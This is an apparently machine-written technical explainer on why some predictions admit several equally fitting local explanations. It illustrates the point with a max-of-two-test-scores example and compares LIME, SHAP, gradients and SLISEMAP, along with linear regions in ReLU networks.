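# Cases that more than one local explanation fits: why they arise, how to read them and how to report them

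## What a local explanation is and how its fit is measured

A local explanation is a simple model that approximates a complex one near a single input, so that a person can see which features of that input mattered to the prediction. Local explanations are part of explainable AI, the area of machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of models such as neural networks and random forests understandable to the people who rely on them. Part of the demand for explanations comes from people affected by the models' predictions. Automated systems now help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that many people think the applicants have a right to an explanation.

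Suppose a graduate programme scores applicants with a model that takes the better of two test results. One applicant did almost equally well on both tests. The simple model "the score equals the first result" reproduces her score exactly, and "the score equals the second result" misses it by a few hundredths, so both are good approximations for her. Whichever one the programme gives her, she will conclude that the other test was irrelevant. Most explanation methods return a single simple model per prediction, so she will probably never learn that the other one also fits.

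### Terms

The *black-box model*, written f, is the trained model to be explained. An analyst can feed it inputs and read its outputs, but its inner workings are too complex to follow. A *case* is one data point whose prediction needs explaining, such as the applicant above. A *local model*, written g, is a simple model that approximates f for some cases and serves as their explanation. Local models are usually linear, which means they multiply each feature by a fixed number, called its *coefficient*, and add up the results. If a feature has coefficient 3, the output of g rises by 3 whenever that feature rises by 1 and the others stay the same.

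An *attribution* is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measures how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Coefficients can differ from attributions, although people often read them as attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a feature's contribution in a linear model with independent features as its coefficient times the difference between its value in this case and its average value. A feature with a large coefficient therefore contributes nothing when its value equals the average.

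If f is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, its *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. For a two-class model that outputs a probability, this is normally where the probability crosses 0.5. A regression model outputs a number, so it has no decision boundary, but it can still have a border between local models, where the simple model that best describes f changes.

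### Gradients, LIME, SHAP and SLISEMAP

The gradient of f at a case is the list of its slopes there, one for each feature. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of the class probability as an explanation. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. In one test they explained a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. The explanation for one species was that its petals are smaller than those of *versicolor*, and for the other that they are larger. No single slope for the whole dataset could express both. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, point out that random forests do not have well-defined gradients and that those of neural networks can be very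 noisy.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no slopes, only the ability to run f on new inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the case as a set of switches, for instance which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible. LIME then creates many variants of the case by turning switches off at random, runs f on every variant, and fits a linear model to the outputs. (For numerical features in a table, the software adds random noise to create the variants.) Closer variants count for more. The quantity to minimise is the sum, over all variants z, of

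π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²),

plus a penalty that keeps the number of features small. D(z) is the distance between the variant and the case, and σ is the *neighbourhood width*, which sets how far from the case the method looks. A variant at distance σ gets a weight of about 0.37 and one at twice that distance about 0.02. The result reads like a short list of evidence. In an illustration by Ribeiro and his co-authors, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache in favour and the absence of fatigue against.

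SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory. It treats the features as members of a team and the prediction as the team's earnings, and asks for a fair split. Write v(S) for the average output of f when the features in the set S keep the values they have in this case and the remaining features vary as they do in the data. The SHAP value of a feature is the change in v when that feature joins the set, averaged over all orders in which the features could join. With two features, the value of the first is

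φ₁ = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

Lundberg and Lee tested the idea by giving people a story about three men who together earn as many dollars as the highest score any of them achieves. The scores are 5, 4 and 0, so they earn $5. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after him, which averages to $3. The second adds $4 or nothing, which averages to $2, and the third adds nothing. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. SHAP values always add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee also show that only one additive attribution has this property and two others they consider desirable. The split of credit is therefore unique for a given v, but more than one simple model may still fit the case.

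SLISEMAP works on a whole dataset at once. Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, fit one local model per case and at the same time place all the cases on a map, usually a flat one, so that cases with similar local models lie near each other. The method creates no artificial variants. It takes the local model of case i, applies it to every case j in the data, and measures how far the result is from the output of f. Each error counts in proportion to how close i and j are on the map. The total over all pairs, plus a penalty on large coefficients, is the loss that SLISEMAP minimises:

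Loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ)) + Σᵢ Gᵢ, with Wᵢⱼ = exp(−Dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−Dᵢₖ).

Here Dᵢⱼ is the straight-line distance between i and j on the map, ℓ is the error of a single prediction (the squared error in regression) and Gᵢ is the penalty for local model i. A neighbour at distance 1 counts about 0.37 times as much as case i itself, and one at distance 3 about 0.05 times. The algorithm adjusts the map positions and the coefficients together, so two cases with very different features can end up close together on the map if the same local model fits them both.

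SLISEMAP fixes the overall spread of the map. Otherwise the cases could move so far apart that each local model would have to fit only its own case, which any model can do. A very large fixed spread has the same effect, while a very small one makes all cases share one local model. The spread plays roughly the same role as σ in LIME.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that uses regression) all choose the linear model with the smallest expected loss over some neighbourhood of the case. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and the loss they use. For the gradient, the neighbourhood shrinks to the case itself and the loss compares slopes instead of outputs. SLISEMAP was not among the eight methods the paper analysed, but its loss has the same parts, with closeness on the map defining the neighbourhood.

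### The running example

Björklund and colleagues introduce SLISEMAP with a toy function that is also about the smallest example of the problem. They drew 99 data points with four features from a normal distribution. Their black-box model returns the largest of the first three features and ignores the fourth. SLISEMAP sorted the points into three clusters, and the local model in each cluster used only the feature that was largest there.

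A version with two features is enough for most purposes and allows every calculation to be done by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), g₁(x₁, x₂) = x₁, g₂(x₁, x₂) = x₂.

This is the graduate programme's scoring model, where x₁ and x₂ are the two test results, rescaled so that the average is 0 and a typical deviation from it is 1. g₁ has coefficients 1 and 0, and g₂ has coefficients 0 and 1. Case A has results of 2.0 and 0.5. Case B, the applicant introduced at the beginning, has 1.05 and 1.00.

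| | f | g₁ | g₂ | Squared error of g₁ | Squared error of g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (2.0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Case B (1.05, 1.00) | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0025 |

The second local model is useless for case A, but for case B it is off by 0.05, which few people would notice in a score.

The two local models predict different effects when a test result changes. If applicant B retakes the second test and gets 1.20, her score rises to 1.20. The second local model predicts this correctly, while the first predicts no change. If she raises her first result to 1.25 instead, only the first local model predicts the new score correctly. Each model is accurate for changes to one of the tests, so anyone who sees only one model will be wrong about the other test.

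### Fidelity and tolerance

*Fidelity* is how closely a local model reproduces the output of f. The squared errors in the table measure it for single cases, and smaller is better because they are losses. Seppäläinen and colleagues also define fidelity as a loss, and note the paradox that lower fidelity is then better. Other papers use scales on which higher is better. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports local fidelity as R², for which 1 is a perfect fit and a negative value is worse than always predicting the same constant. A fidelity of 0.9 could therefore be a very good or a very poor fit, depending on whether the paper reports R² or a loss. For classifiers, the loss usually compares probabilities. Burger's version, discussed below, squares the difference between the two predicted probabilities, and SLISEMAP uses a related measure, the Hellinger distance.

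A *tolerance* is the largest loss at which a local model still counts as fitting a case. With a tolerance of 0.01, which allows the output to be off by 0.1, both local models fit case B and only g₁ fits case A, so B has two explanations and A has one. These counts depend on the tolerance and mean little without it. At 0.001, B would also have only one explanation. At 2.5, A would have two, though hardly anyone would accept a local model that gives 0.5 when the score is 2.0.

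The count also depends on which local models are considered. Infinitely many linear models fit case B perfectly, including x₂ + 0.05 and a constant model that always outputs 1.05. The models g₁ and g₂ stand out because each is exact wherever its own feature is the larger one. Ribeiro and colleagues' notion of local fidelity requires an explanation to match the behaviour of f near the case. It therefore makes sense to measure the loss both at the case and around it.

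The two measurements can disagree considerably. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on a synthetic two-class problem and picked 50 cases almost exactly on its decision boundary (predicted probability between 0.49 and 0.51). He fitted a logistic model (a linear model whose output is squeezed into a probability) around each case and tested it on fresh points nearby. The mean squared difference from the network's probability was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109, about twice as large, within a distance of 0.3 from the case. At the cases themselves, the logistic model was off by 0.19 on average. The overall figure was lower because 78% of the test points lay at least 0.7 away from the case and only 4% lay within 0.3. This is one synthetic problem with a fairly wide neighbourhood, so the factor of two may not be typical, but it shows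 that a local model can fit well on average and still fit poorly at the case being explained.

A good fit is also little evidence that the coefficients are the only reasonable ones. In another experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census data, using LIME's fitting procedure with several ways of drawing the sample. Shuffling the columns of the sample, which breaks up the relationships between features, left the mean squared error on held-out data nearly unchanged, between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Yet the feature with the largest coefficient changed in 16% to 20% of cases. Part of this is noise, since just redrawing the sample changed the top feature in 8% of cases. The rest suggests that on real data, as in the toy example, local models with much the same fit can give different features the largest coefficient.

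### Where the observation comes from

Björklund and colleagues described the problem in their original paper (preprint 2022; *Machine Learning*, 2023). They imagine adding a point to their toy dataset in which two of the three relevant features tie for the largest value. The point fits equally well into two clusters, so it has two possible explanations. Case B is a slightly less exact example. They report that this also happens with real data, and that SLISEMAP can reveal it where methods that return a single local model cannot.

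In *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data*, Seppäläinen, Björklund and colleagues (2023), from the same Helsinki group, applied SLISEMAP to molecules and particle jets. They advised care in studying individual molecules within a cluster, because a given molecule might just as well have landed in another one. Two members of the group later claimed in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that local models of this kind are commonly not unique, whichever method produces them. They cite direct documentation only for SLISEMAP. For other methods, they infer non-uniqueness from the known instability of the explanations and from the many attempts to repair LIME. The inference is plausible, but instability can have other causes, such as too small a sample, so it does not establish non-uniqueness in any particular case.

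## Why a case where two local models meet fits both

Applicant B's score fits two local models partly because a single prediction barely constrains the coefficients of a linear model. Requiring the model to fit nearby cases too rules out most of the possible coefficients, but it can still leave two candidates where two good local models cross.

### One case puts one condition on the coefficients

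With d features, a linear model

g(x) = b₀ + b₁·x₁ + … + b_d·x_d

has d + 1 unknown coefficients, counting the constant b₀. Reproducing the output of f at one case gives a single equation for all of them. For applicant B the equation is

b₀ + 1.05·b₁ + 1.00·b₂ = 1.05.

For any b₁ and b₂, some constant b₀ satisfies the equation, so infinitely many models fit her score exactly. One of them is 2.10 − x₁, which is absurd because a better first test lowers the score. Even more models fit if the output may be off by 0.1, because the left-hand side can then be anything from 0.95 to 1.15.

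An exact fit at one point may be a poor guide to what happens right next to it. Take f(x) = x² at x = 3. The model 3x, which treats one factor in x·x as the fixed number 3, gives the correct value of 9, and so does the tangent 6x − 9. At x = 3.1 the true value is 9.61, and the tangent gives 9.60 but the first model only 9.30. Different linear maps can also match a large language model's output at a single input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, altered how the gradient is computed for a given input text so that the resulting linear map reproduced the model's output almost exactly. This worked for several families of open models, up to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. Such a map may well be informative about the computation behind that one output, but its near-perfect fit there is no evidence that it describes the model's response to a different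 input.

An applicant with results of (1.0, 1.0) on the two tests has two neighbours, with results of (1.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.9). Their scores are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, respectively. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.1·b₁ = 0.1, so b₁ = 1. Subtracting the third from the first gives b₂ = 0, and b₀ = 0 follows. Only g₁ fits all three cases. In general, d + 1 cases are enough to fix a linear model with d features, provided they do not all lie on one line (for two features) or one plane (for three).

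Two other neighbours, (1.0, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.0), are exactly as close to the tied applicant as the first two. Their scores are 1.1 and 1.0, so the same steps give b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, which is g₂. No linear model fits all five applicants exactly, because b₁ would have to be 1 for one pair of neighbours and 0 for the other.

In SLISEMAP, the optimisation also determines which points are neighbours. The tied applicant can be placed on the map among people who did better on the first test, where g₁ fits her and everyone around her, or among people who did better on the second test, where g₂ does. The total loss is practically the same in both positions, so it gives no good basis for choosing between them.

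Methods that fix the neighbourhood in advance avoid this tie, but someone has to choose the neighbourhood. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, discuss the version of the problem in which every feature is either on or off. Ten such features have 1,024 possible settings, but a linear model has only 11 coefficients to fit the outputs. Most outputs will therefore be approximate, and the coefficients depend on which settings get the most weight. LIME gives more weight to settings near the case. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that compares the input with a reference input, uses only the nearest ones, and SHAP averages over all of them. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that none of these weightings is better than the others a priori. They also give an example, adapted from the computer scientist Tim Miller, of a person who will believe that an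 insect is really a spider only if it turns out to have eight legs and no wings. A linear model has to say that the belief depends on the legs, on the wings, or weakly on both, and none of these answers shows that both conditions are necessary.

### How many cases lie near an intersection

Consider two local models with coefficient vectors bᵢ and bⱼ and constants cᵢ and cⱼ. Their intersection is the set of inputs that satisfy

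(bᵢ − bⱼ)·x + cᵢ − cⱼ = 0.

With two features, the boundary where two local models meet is a line. With three it is a plane, and in general it has one dimension fewer than the input space. In the running example it is the line x₁ = x₂. If test results can take any value, the probability that an applicant lies exactly on that line is zero. Cases that fit both models are common only because the tolerance widens the line into a band.

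For every applicant, one of g₁ and g₂ is exact and the other is off by |x₁ − x₂|, so both models fit only in the band where the two results are close. Suppose the results are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their difference g₁ − g₂ is then normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The squared error of the worse model is at most 0.01 when the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which happens for about 5.6% of applicants. A generous tolerance of 0.25, which allows an error of half a standard deviation of a test result, raises the share to about 28%.

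For any two linear models with equal constants and independent standard normal features, the difference has standard deviation ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖, the length of the vector between the two lists of coefficients. If e is the largest acceptable gap between the two outputs, then

share of cases = 2·Φ(e / ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For small e this is about 0.8·e / ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖, so doubling the difference between the models roughly halves the share. Almost every case fits two models that are nearly identical, which is of little interest. Cases that fit two very different models are rarer and matter more.

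Real test results tend to be positively correlated. A correlation of ρ reduces the variance of the difference between two results from 2 to 2·(1 − ρ), which makes near-ties more common. Adding a third test also makes near-ties for first place more likely. The table gives the share of applicants for whom at least two of the single-test models fit.

| Tolerance (squared error) | Two independent tests | Two tests with correlation 0.8 | Three independent tests |
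|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 13% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 57% | 38% |

The last column applies to the original SLISEMAP toy dataset, whose black-box model outputs the largest of three features. At the stricter tolerance, about 8 of the dataset's 99 points should fit two clusters. Real data will not be exactly normal, so these figures are a rough guide to the size of the effect.

Two local models can both fit a case only if they nearly agree on it. If each is within e of f, they differ by at most 2e, so they cannot both fit a case far from their intersection. But they can also agree and both be wrong. For example, an applicant with results of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 lies exactly on the intersection of the first two models, which both give 0.5, but her score is 2.0.

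### Decision boundary, border and intersection

Being near an intersection is different from being near a decision boundary, where a classifier nearly chose the other class, so ambiguous explanations are not necessarily found among the close calls. Suppose the programme admits everyone with a score of at least 1, so the class rule is max(x₁, x₂) ≥ 1.

| Applicant | f | g₁ | g₂ | On the decision boundary? | Local models that fit |
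|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | Yes | g₁ |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | No | g₁ and g₂ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | g₁ and g₂ |

The first applicant only just gets in, but the explanation is clear because her second result was far too low to matter. The second applicant is 2.8 units from the nearest point on the decision boundary and has two explanations, because either result alone would easily have got her in. An analyst who checked only applicants near the boundary would find the third applicant but miss the second.

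The border between local models is yet another place, although it is easy to confuse with the intersection because in the running example they are the same line. They come apart when f jumps. Let f have one feature, with

f(x) = x for x < 0, and f(x) = 2 − x for x ≥ 0.

The best local model is x to the left of the border at 0 and 2 − x to the right of it. The two models intersect at x = 1, where both give the correct output of 1, although this point is well inside the right-hand region. At x = 0.01, just to the right of the border, f is 1.99. The right-hand model gives exactly this value and the left-hand model gives 0.01, so only the right-hand model fits.

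Jumps are common in practice. The output of a decision tree changes abruptly wherever the tree splits the data, and a random forest also has jumps because it averages many such trees. If f is instead continuous and exactly linear on each side of a border, both models give the correct output on the border. The border then lies within the intersection, although the intersection may extend beyond it.

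The two fits at x = 1 also differ greatly in quality. The left-hand model has a slope of +1 there, while f has a slope of −1, so anyone who used that model as an explanation would get the direction of the effect wrong. Its output is right at x = 1 only because the two lines cross there. For the tied applicant, by contrast, each local model is exact for everyone on its own side of the border. A loss measured at the case alone is zero in both situations, but measuring it over a neighbourhood helps to tell them apart. If x ranges evenly from 1 − w to 1 + w, the mean squared error of the left-hand model is 4w²/3, or 0.003 for w = 0.05 and 0.33 for w = 0.5. Its fit therefore looks excellent in the small neighbourhood and poor in the wider one, while the right-hand model is exact in both.

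### How the loss changes the count for a classifier

For classifiers, the number of local models that fit a case also depends on how one measures the error. A logistic local model is linear in the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. A given gap in log-odds can be a large or a tiny gap in probability, which is what the loss usually measures. For two classes, the squared Hellinger distance that SLISEMAP uses is

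H²(p, q) = 1 − √(p·q) − √((1 − p)·(1 − q)),

where p is the output of f and q that of the local model.

| f | Local model | Gap in log-odds | Squared Hellinger loss | Squared difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.113 | 0.168 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 2.31 | 0.002 | 0.00008 |

The local model makes the same error in log-odds in both rows, but the Hellinger loss is almost 50 times as large in the first row, and the squared difference in probability is about 2,000 times as large.

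A fixed tolerance is therefore much stricter near the decision boundary. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 in squared Hellinger loss. If f gives 0.50, the local model must give a probability between about 0.36 and 0.64, which keeps its log-odds within 0.57 of the correct value. If f gives 0.99, any probability from about 0.943 upwards is within the tolerance. The log-odds can then be 1.8 too low, or too high by any amount, because even a predicted probability of exactly 1 has a loss of only 0.005. The coefficients act on the log-odds, so they can also vary far more away from the boundary.

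The graduate programme example shows how this affects the number of explanations that fit. Let the log-odds of admission be 3·(max(x₁, x₂) − 1), and take two applicants with scores of (1, 0) and (3, 2). Both scored one unit higher on the first test than on the second. A local model that uses only the second test has a Hellinger loss of 0.156 for the first applicant and 0.014 for the second. At a tolerance of 0.02, the first applicant, who is on the decision boundary, has one explanation, while the second, who was almost certain to be admitted, has two.

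SLISEMAP can also use squared errors in log-odds, which gives the second-test model a loss of 9 for both applicants. Which scale is better depends on the use. The gap between 0.99 and 0.999 matters little to someone who needs a stand-in for the classifier's probabilities, but it matters to someone who reads the coefficients as reasons, because a confident prediction can let a model with the wrong coefficients pass the test. Whether the explanations of confident predictions vary more in practice is an empirical question.

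### The linear pieces of neural networks

Many neural networks have exact local models whose borders researchers can calculate. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network alternates between weighted sums and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron is on when its weighted sum z is positive and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so it is exactly linear. A set of inputs that share one such linear function is a *linear region*.

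The running example is itself a very small network of this kind, because

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

A ReLU network with a single neuron that switches at x₁ = x₂ has two linear regions, one on each side of that border. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so the linear models of two neighbouring regions give the same output on the border between them, and both are correct there.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give a formula for the distance from an input x to the nearest border:

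distance = the smallest value, over all neurons, of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖.

Here z(x) is the input to the neuron's ReLU, including the neuron's constant term, and ‖∇z(x)‖ is how fast z changes in its steepest direction. In the example, z = x₁ − x₂ and ‖∇z‖ = √2, so applicant A is 1.06 from the border and applicant B is 0.035 from it. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses such distances to measure how close a network's internal representations are to falling under a different linear map.

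In theory, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the depth of a network, but Hanin and Rolnick proved that networks with random weights typically have far fewer. The average number of regions along a straight line through the input space is roughly proportional to the number of neurons. They also proved that the average distance to the nearest border is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. They then trained networks on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and measured this distance from 10,000 random points. Throughout training, the average distance multiplied by the number of neurons stayed between 0.4 and 1.5, and real images gave similar results. For a network with three layers of 64 neurons, the average distance would be between 0.002 and 0.008. Spread evenly over all the pixels, a step of this length changes each pixel by less than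 0.0003. In one small network, however, the distances for different inputs varied over many orders of magnitude.

Training also affects how densely the borders are packed. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same type of network with seven methods and counted the regions in a flat slice through three images from different classes. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions, while a network trained with SimSiam, which learns from unlabelled images, had 3,653. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the counts ranged from 8,080 to 78,178. The networks with fewer regions were often less accurate, but accuracy does not explain the whole difference. At about 84% accuracy on MNIST, a network trained with labels had 7,200 regions, while one trained with SimCLR, which does not use labels, had 4,297.

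Findings differ on whether borders are denser near the data. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, found that spheres around training points tend to contain more regions than spheres around arbitrary points, whereas Hanin and Rolnick saw little difference in distance to the borders. The length of training may partly explain the disagreement. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, trained a network on 1,000 MNIST images and found that the density of borders near the data dropped late in training. They connect this with earlier experiments by Humayun and colleagues, in which the network became flat around the data points and the borders gathered around the decision boundary. In networks like these, the decision boundary would be a sensible place to look for borders. But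 this clustering results from training and does not follow from the geometry, and Patel and Montúfar report more complicated behaviour in other settings.

Because a typical image is so close to a border, nearly every image has two explanations in a trivial sense, since the linear model from the other side of the nearest border usually fits very well. Suppose one neuron switches at that border, and let c be the weight of its output in the network's output. The two linear models then differ by |c·z(x)| in their output and by c·∇z in their coefficients. In the running example, c is 1 and the switch replaces one test with the other. In a network with hundreds of neurons, a single neuron usually contributes only a small part of the total slope, so the two models will be nearly the same. They will probably give different readings of the case only if many neurons switch or if the one that switches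 is unusually influential.

Recent experiments support the idea that most individual switches matter little. *Flat oceans* (2026) examines edits that push a network's neurons across their switching points. Accurate networks can have many such crossings with only a small effect on the output, and the crossings become less frequent later in training.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found a similar gap in language models. They took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in". They replaced the model's internal state after the first layer with a blend that shifted gradually from one prompt's state to the other's, and recorded the output. For dissimilar prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, changed sharply, then stayed nearly constant again. Hundreds or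 thousands of the model's gates, which play a similar role to ReLU neurons, changed sign along the way, but the output appeared to cross only one major border. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after longer training, and an untrained model showed almost none. Janiak and colleagues tested fairly small models and report that Gemma was an exception.

The coarse borders also seem to be the meaningful ones. Similar prompts tended to fall within one stable region, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the density of linear-region borders reflects semantic boundaries in both image and language models. This suggests that substantially different explanations are more likely at the few coarse borders than at the many fine ones. That is an inference, because these experiments changed internal states and did not fit local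 models to input features.

Modern language models do not have exact linear regions. Many networks use smooth functions in place of the ReLU. GELU, for example, approaches a straight line for large positive and negative inputs but bends gradually in between. Language models also contain attention, which lets one word's representation draw on those of other words. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) break each layer into piecewise-linear parts and describe attention as a second process that moves a word's representation from one family of pieces to another. For smooth models, it is better to think of a border as a zone where the best local model gradually changes.

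### Is non-uniqueness inherent to local explanation?

In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen and colleagues argue that alternative explanations are inherent to local models (which they call local surrogate models), not merely common. Elsewhere in the paper, they present a closely related claim, that all such methods are unstable, as a hypothesis. They ask the reader to picture the output of f as a curved surface and each local model as a flat plane resting against it. The plane can tilt in many ways and still fit reasonably well. They add that at a sharp peak, even the gradient of an exactly known function is undefined.

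Their definition of a local surrogate is precise enough to test this. A model g counts as one if its loss stays within a tolerance at every point within some distance r of the case. Let e be the corresponding error in the output, for example 0.1 for a squared error of 0.01. Any two models that qualify are then at most 2e apart throughout the neighbourhood. Their difference is itself linear, so it can only stay that small if

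‖b − b′‖ ≤ 2e / r,

where b and b′ are the two lists of coefficients. The bound holds for every f, however complicated. If the tolerance is zero, at most one linear model fits, so the first premise of the argument is that some error is acceptable. This is nearly always true in practice.

The curvature in their picture narrows the range of possible tilts, though it may seem to widen it. The range is widest when f is flat, because the plane can then use the whole tolerance for tilting. On a curved surface, the curvature uses up some of the tolerance. Take r = 0.4 and e = 0.1. If f is a straight line, the slope of a local model can be up to 0.25 above or below the true one. If f(x) = x² and the case is at 0, the slope can differ from the true one by only about 0.09. With r above 0.45, no straight line fits x² within the tolerance.

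When f is linear, non-uniqueness is not inherent in any useful sense. Different explanations can fit in a narrow neighbourhood, but widening it leaves only the correct model and slightly inaccurate copies of it. With e = 0.1, a local model's slope can be wrong by as much as 1 if r is 0.1, but by only 0.03 if r is 3. Widening the neighbourhood doesn't worsen the correct model's fit, because that model fits everywhere.

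There is no such remedy for the tied applicant. If the constant is free to adjust, the coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit up to a radius of about 0.14. Between 0.14 and 0.28, the only linear models that fit give some weight to both tests, and beyond 0.28 none fits. An explanation that covers a wider area must allow a larger error, and the alternatives then fit again. A sounder version of the argument is therefore that bends in f prevent the analyst from widening the neighbourhood until only one explanation is left. They do not increase the number of models that fit a given neighbourhood within a given tolerance. The second premise then becomes that f bends or jumps within the area the explanation is meant to cover. This will often be true of neural networks and random forests, but it can fail for many individual cases. For example, applicant A is more than one unit away from the only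 border, and g₁ is exact within that distance.

The argument also assumes that nothing else singles out one model. Some methods, such as SHAP, always return one answer, and least squares with fixed weights normally has a single best solution. But the other models still fit just as well, so such a method solves the problem only if there is a good reason to prefer its answer, for example because its neighbourhood matches the changes the applicant could realistically make.

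A linear f can still have very different explanations if the features do not vary independently. Suppose the score is simply the first test result, and every applicant in the data has the same result on both tests. The coefficients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then all reproduce every score exactly. A penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which SLISEMAP uses, does not distinguish them, because the sum is 1 in all three. The bound above rules out this ambiguity only because it requires a fit in every direction around the case, including combinations of results that no applicant has. LIME tests such combinations, at the risk of relying on unrealistic data, while SLISEMAP avoids them and leaves the ambiguity unresolved.

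Finally, the collection of local models may be quite stable even if one case has two explanations. In their work on molecules and particle jets, Seppäläinen and colleagues check separately whether a new sample of the data yields similar local models and whether a given case keeps the same neighbours on the map. In the running example, new samples of applicants would keep producing g₁ and g₂, while an applicant with tied results could land in a different cluster each time.

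## What LIME, SHAP and gradients return for such a case

For case B, with test results of 1.05 and 1.00, the gradient has a coefficient of 1 for the first test and 0 for the second. A linear model fitted to random variants of the case has coefficients of about 0.51 and 0.49, or 0.56 and 0.44 if the variants stay closer to the case. SHAP attributes 0.55 points of the score to the first test and 0.50 to the second.

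Each method returns a single answer however well another local model fits, so a single answer is no evidence that only one fits.

### The gradient picks a side

The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) wherever the first result is higher and (0, 1) wherever the second is. For case B, the gradient has the same coefficients as g₁. An applicant with the same results in the opposite order, 1.00 and 1.05, gets the same score but the gradient (0, 1). Each applicant would get a clear explanation naming one test, but the two explanations contradict each other.

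Both applicants have the gradient (1, 0), which is correct for small changes but does not show how far it holds. Applicant B's is correct as long as her second result rises by less than 0.05, and applicant A's is correct until her second result rises by 1.5.

An applicant with two equal results has no gradient. Because the maximum is a convex function, she does have *subgradients*, which are the slopes of planes that touch f at her case and never rise above it. Every mixture (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1 is one, because

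t·y₁ + (1 − t)·y₂ ≤ max(y₁, y₂)

for any two results y₁ and y₂: a weighted average can't exceed the larger number. The coefficients of g₁ and g₂ are the two extremes of this range, and nothing in f favours any value of t.

Software usually returns a gradient anyway. Most neural-network libraries set the slope of ReLU to 0 when its input is 0. If a programmer writes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the tied applicant gets the gradient (0, 1). If the programmer writes it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is the same function, the applicant gets (1, 0).

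### A linear fit averages the two sides

LIME fits a linear model over a neighbourhood instead of taking the slope at one point. The result is easiest to calculate if the features stay numerical (the software can also cut them into intervals) and the variants are x + z, where z₁ and z₂ are independent normal noise with standard deviation s. The width s then does the work of LIME's distance weights. With d = x₁ − x₂, the coefficient of the first test is

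Cov(z₁, f(x + z)) / s² = average of ∂f/∂x₁ = P(x₁ + z₁ > x₂ + z₂) = Φ(d / (s√2)).

The first expression is the ordinary least-squares slope for independent features. It equals the average slope of f over the variants by Stein's lemma, which holds for normal noise. The slope of the maximum with respect to x₁ is 1 where the first result is higher and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the probability that the first result is higher. That happens when z₂ − z₁ is less than d, and z₂ − z₁ is normal with standard deviation s√2. The coefficient of the second test is 1 minus that of the first.

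*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses the same lemma to show that, for any f, a linear fit to normally distributed variants of the case has the same expected coefficients as SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at random points around the case.

| Gap between the results (d) | s = 0.05 | s = 0.25 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
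| 0.05 (case B) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 (case A) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The coefficient of the first test, shown in the table, approaches 1 only when the width is small compared with the gap. For a tied applicant, it is 0.50 at every width.

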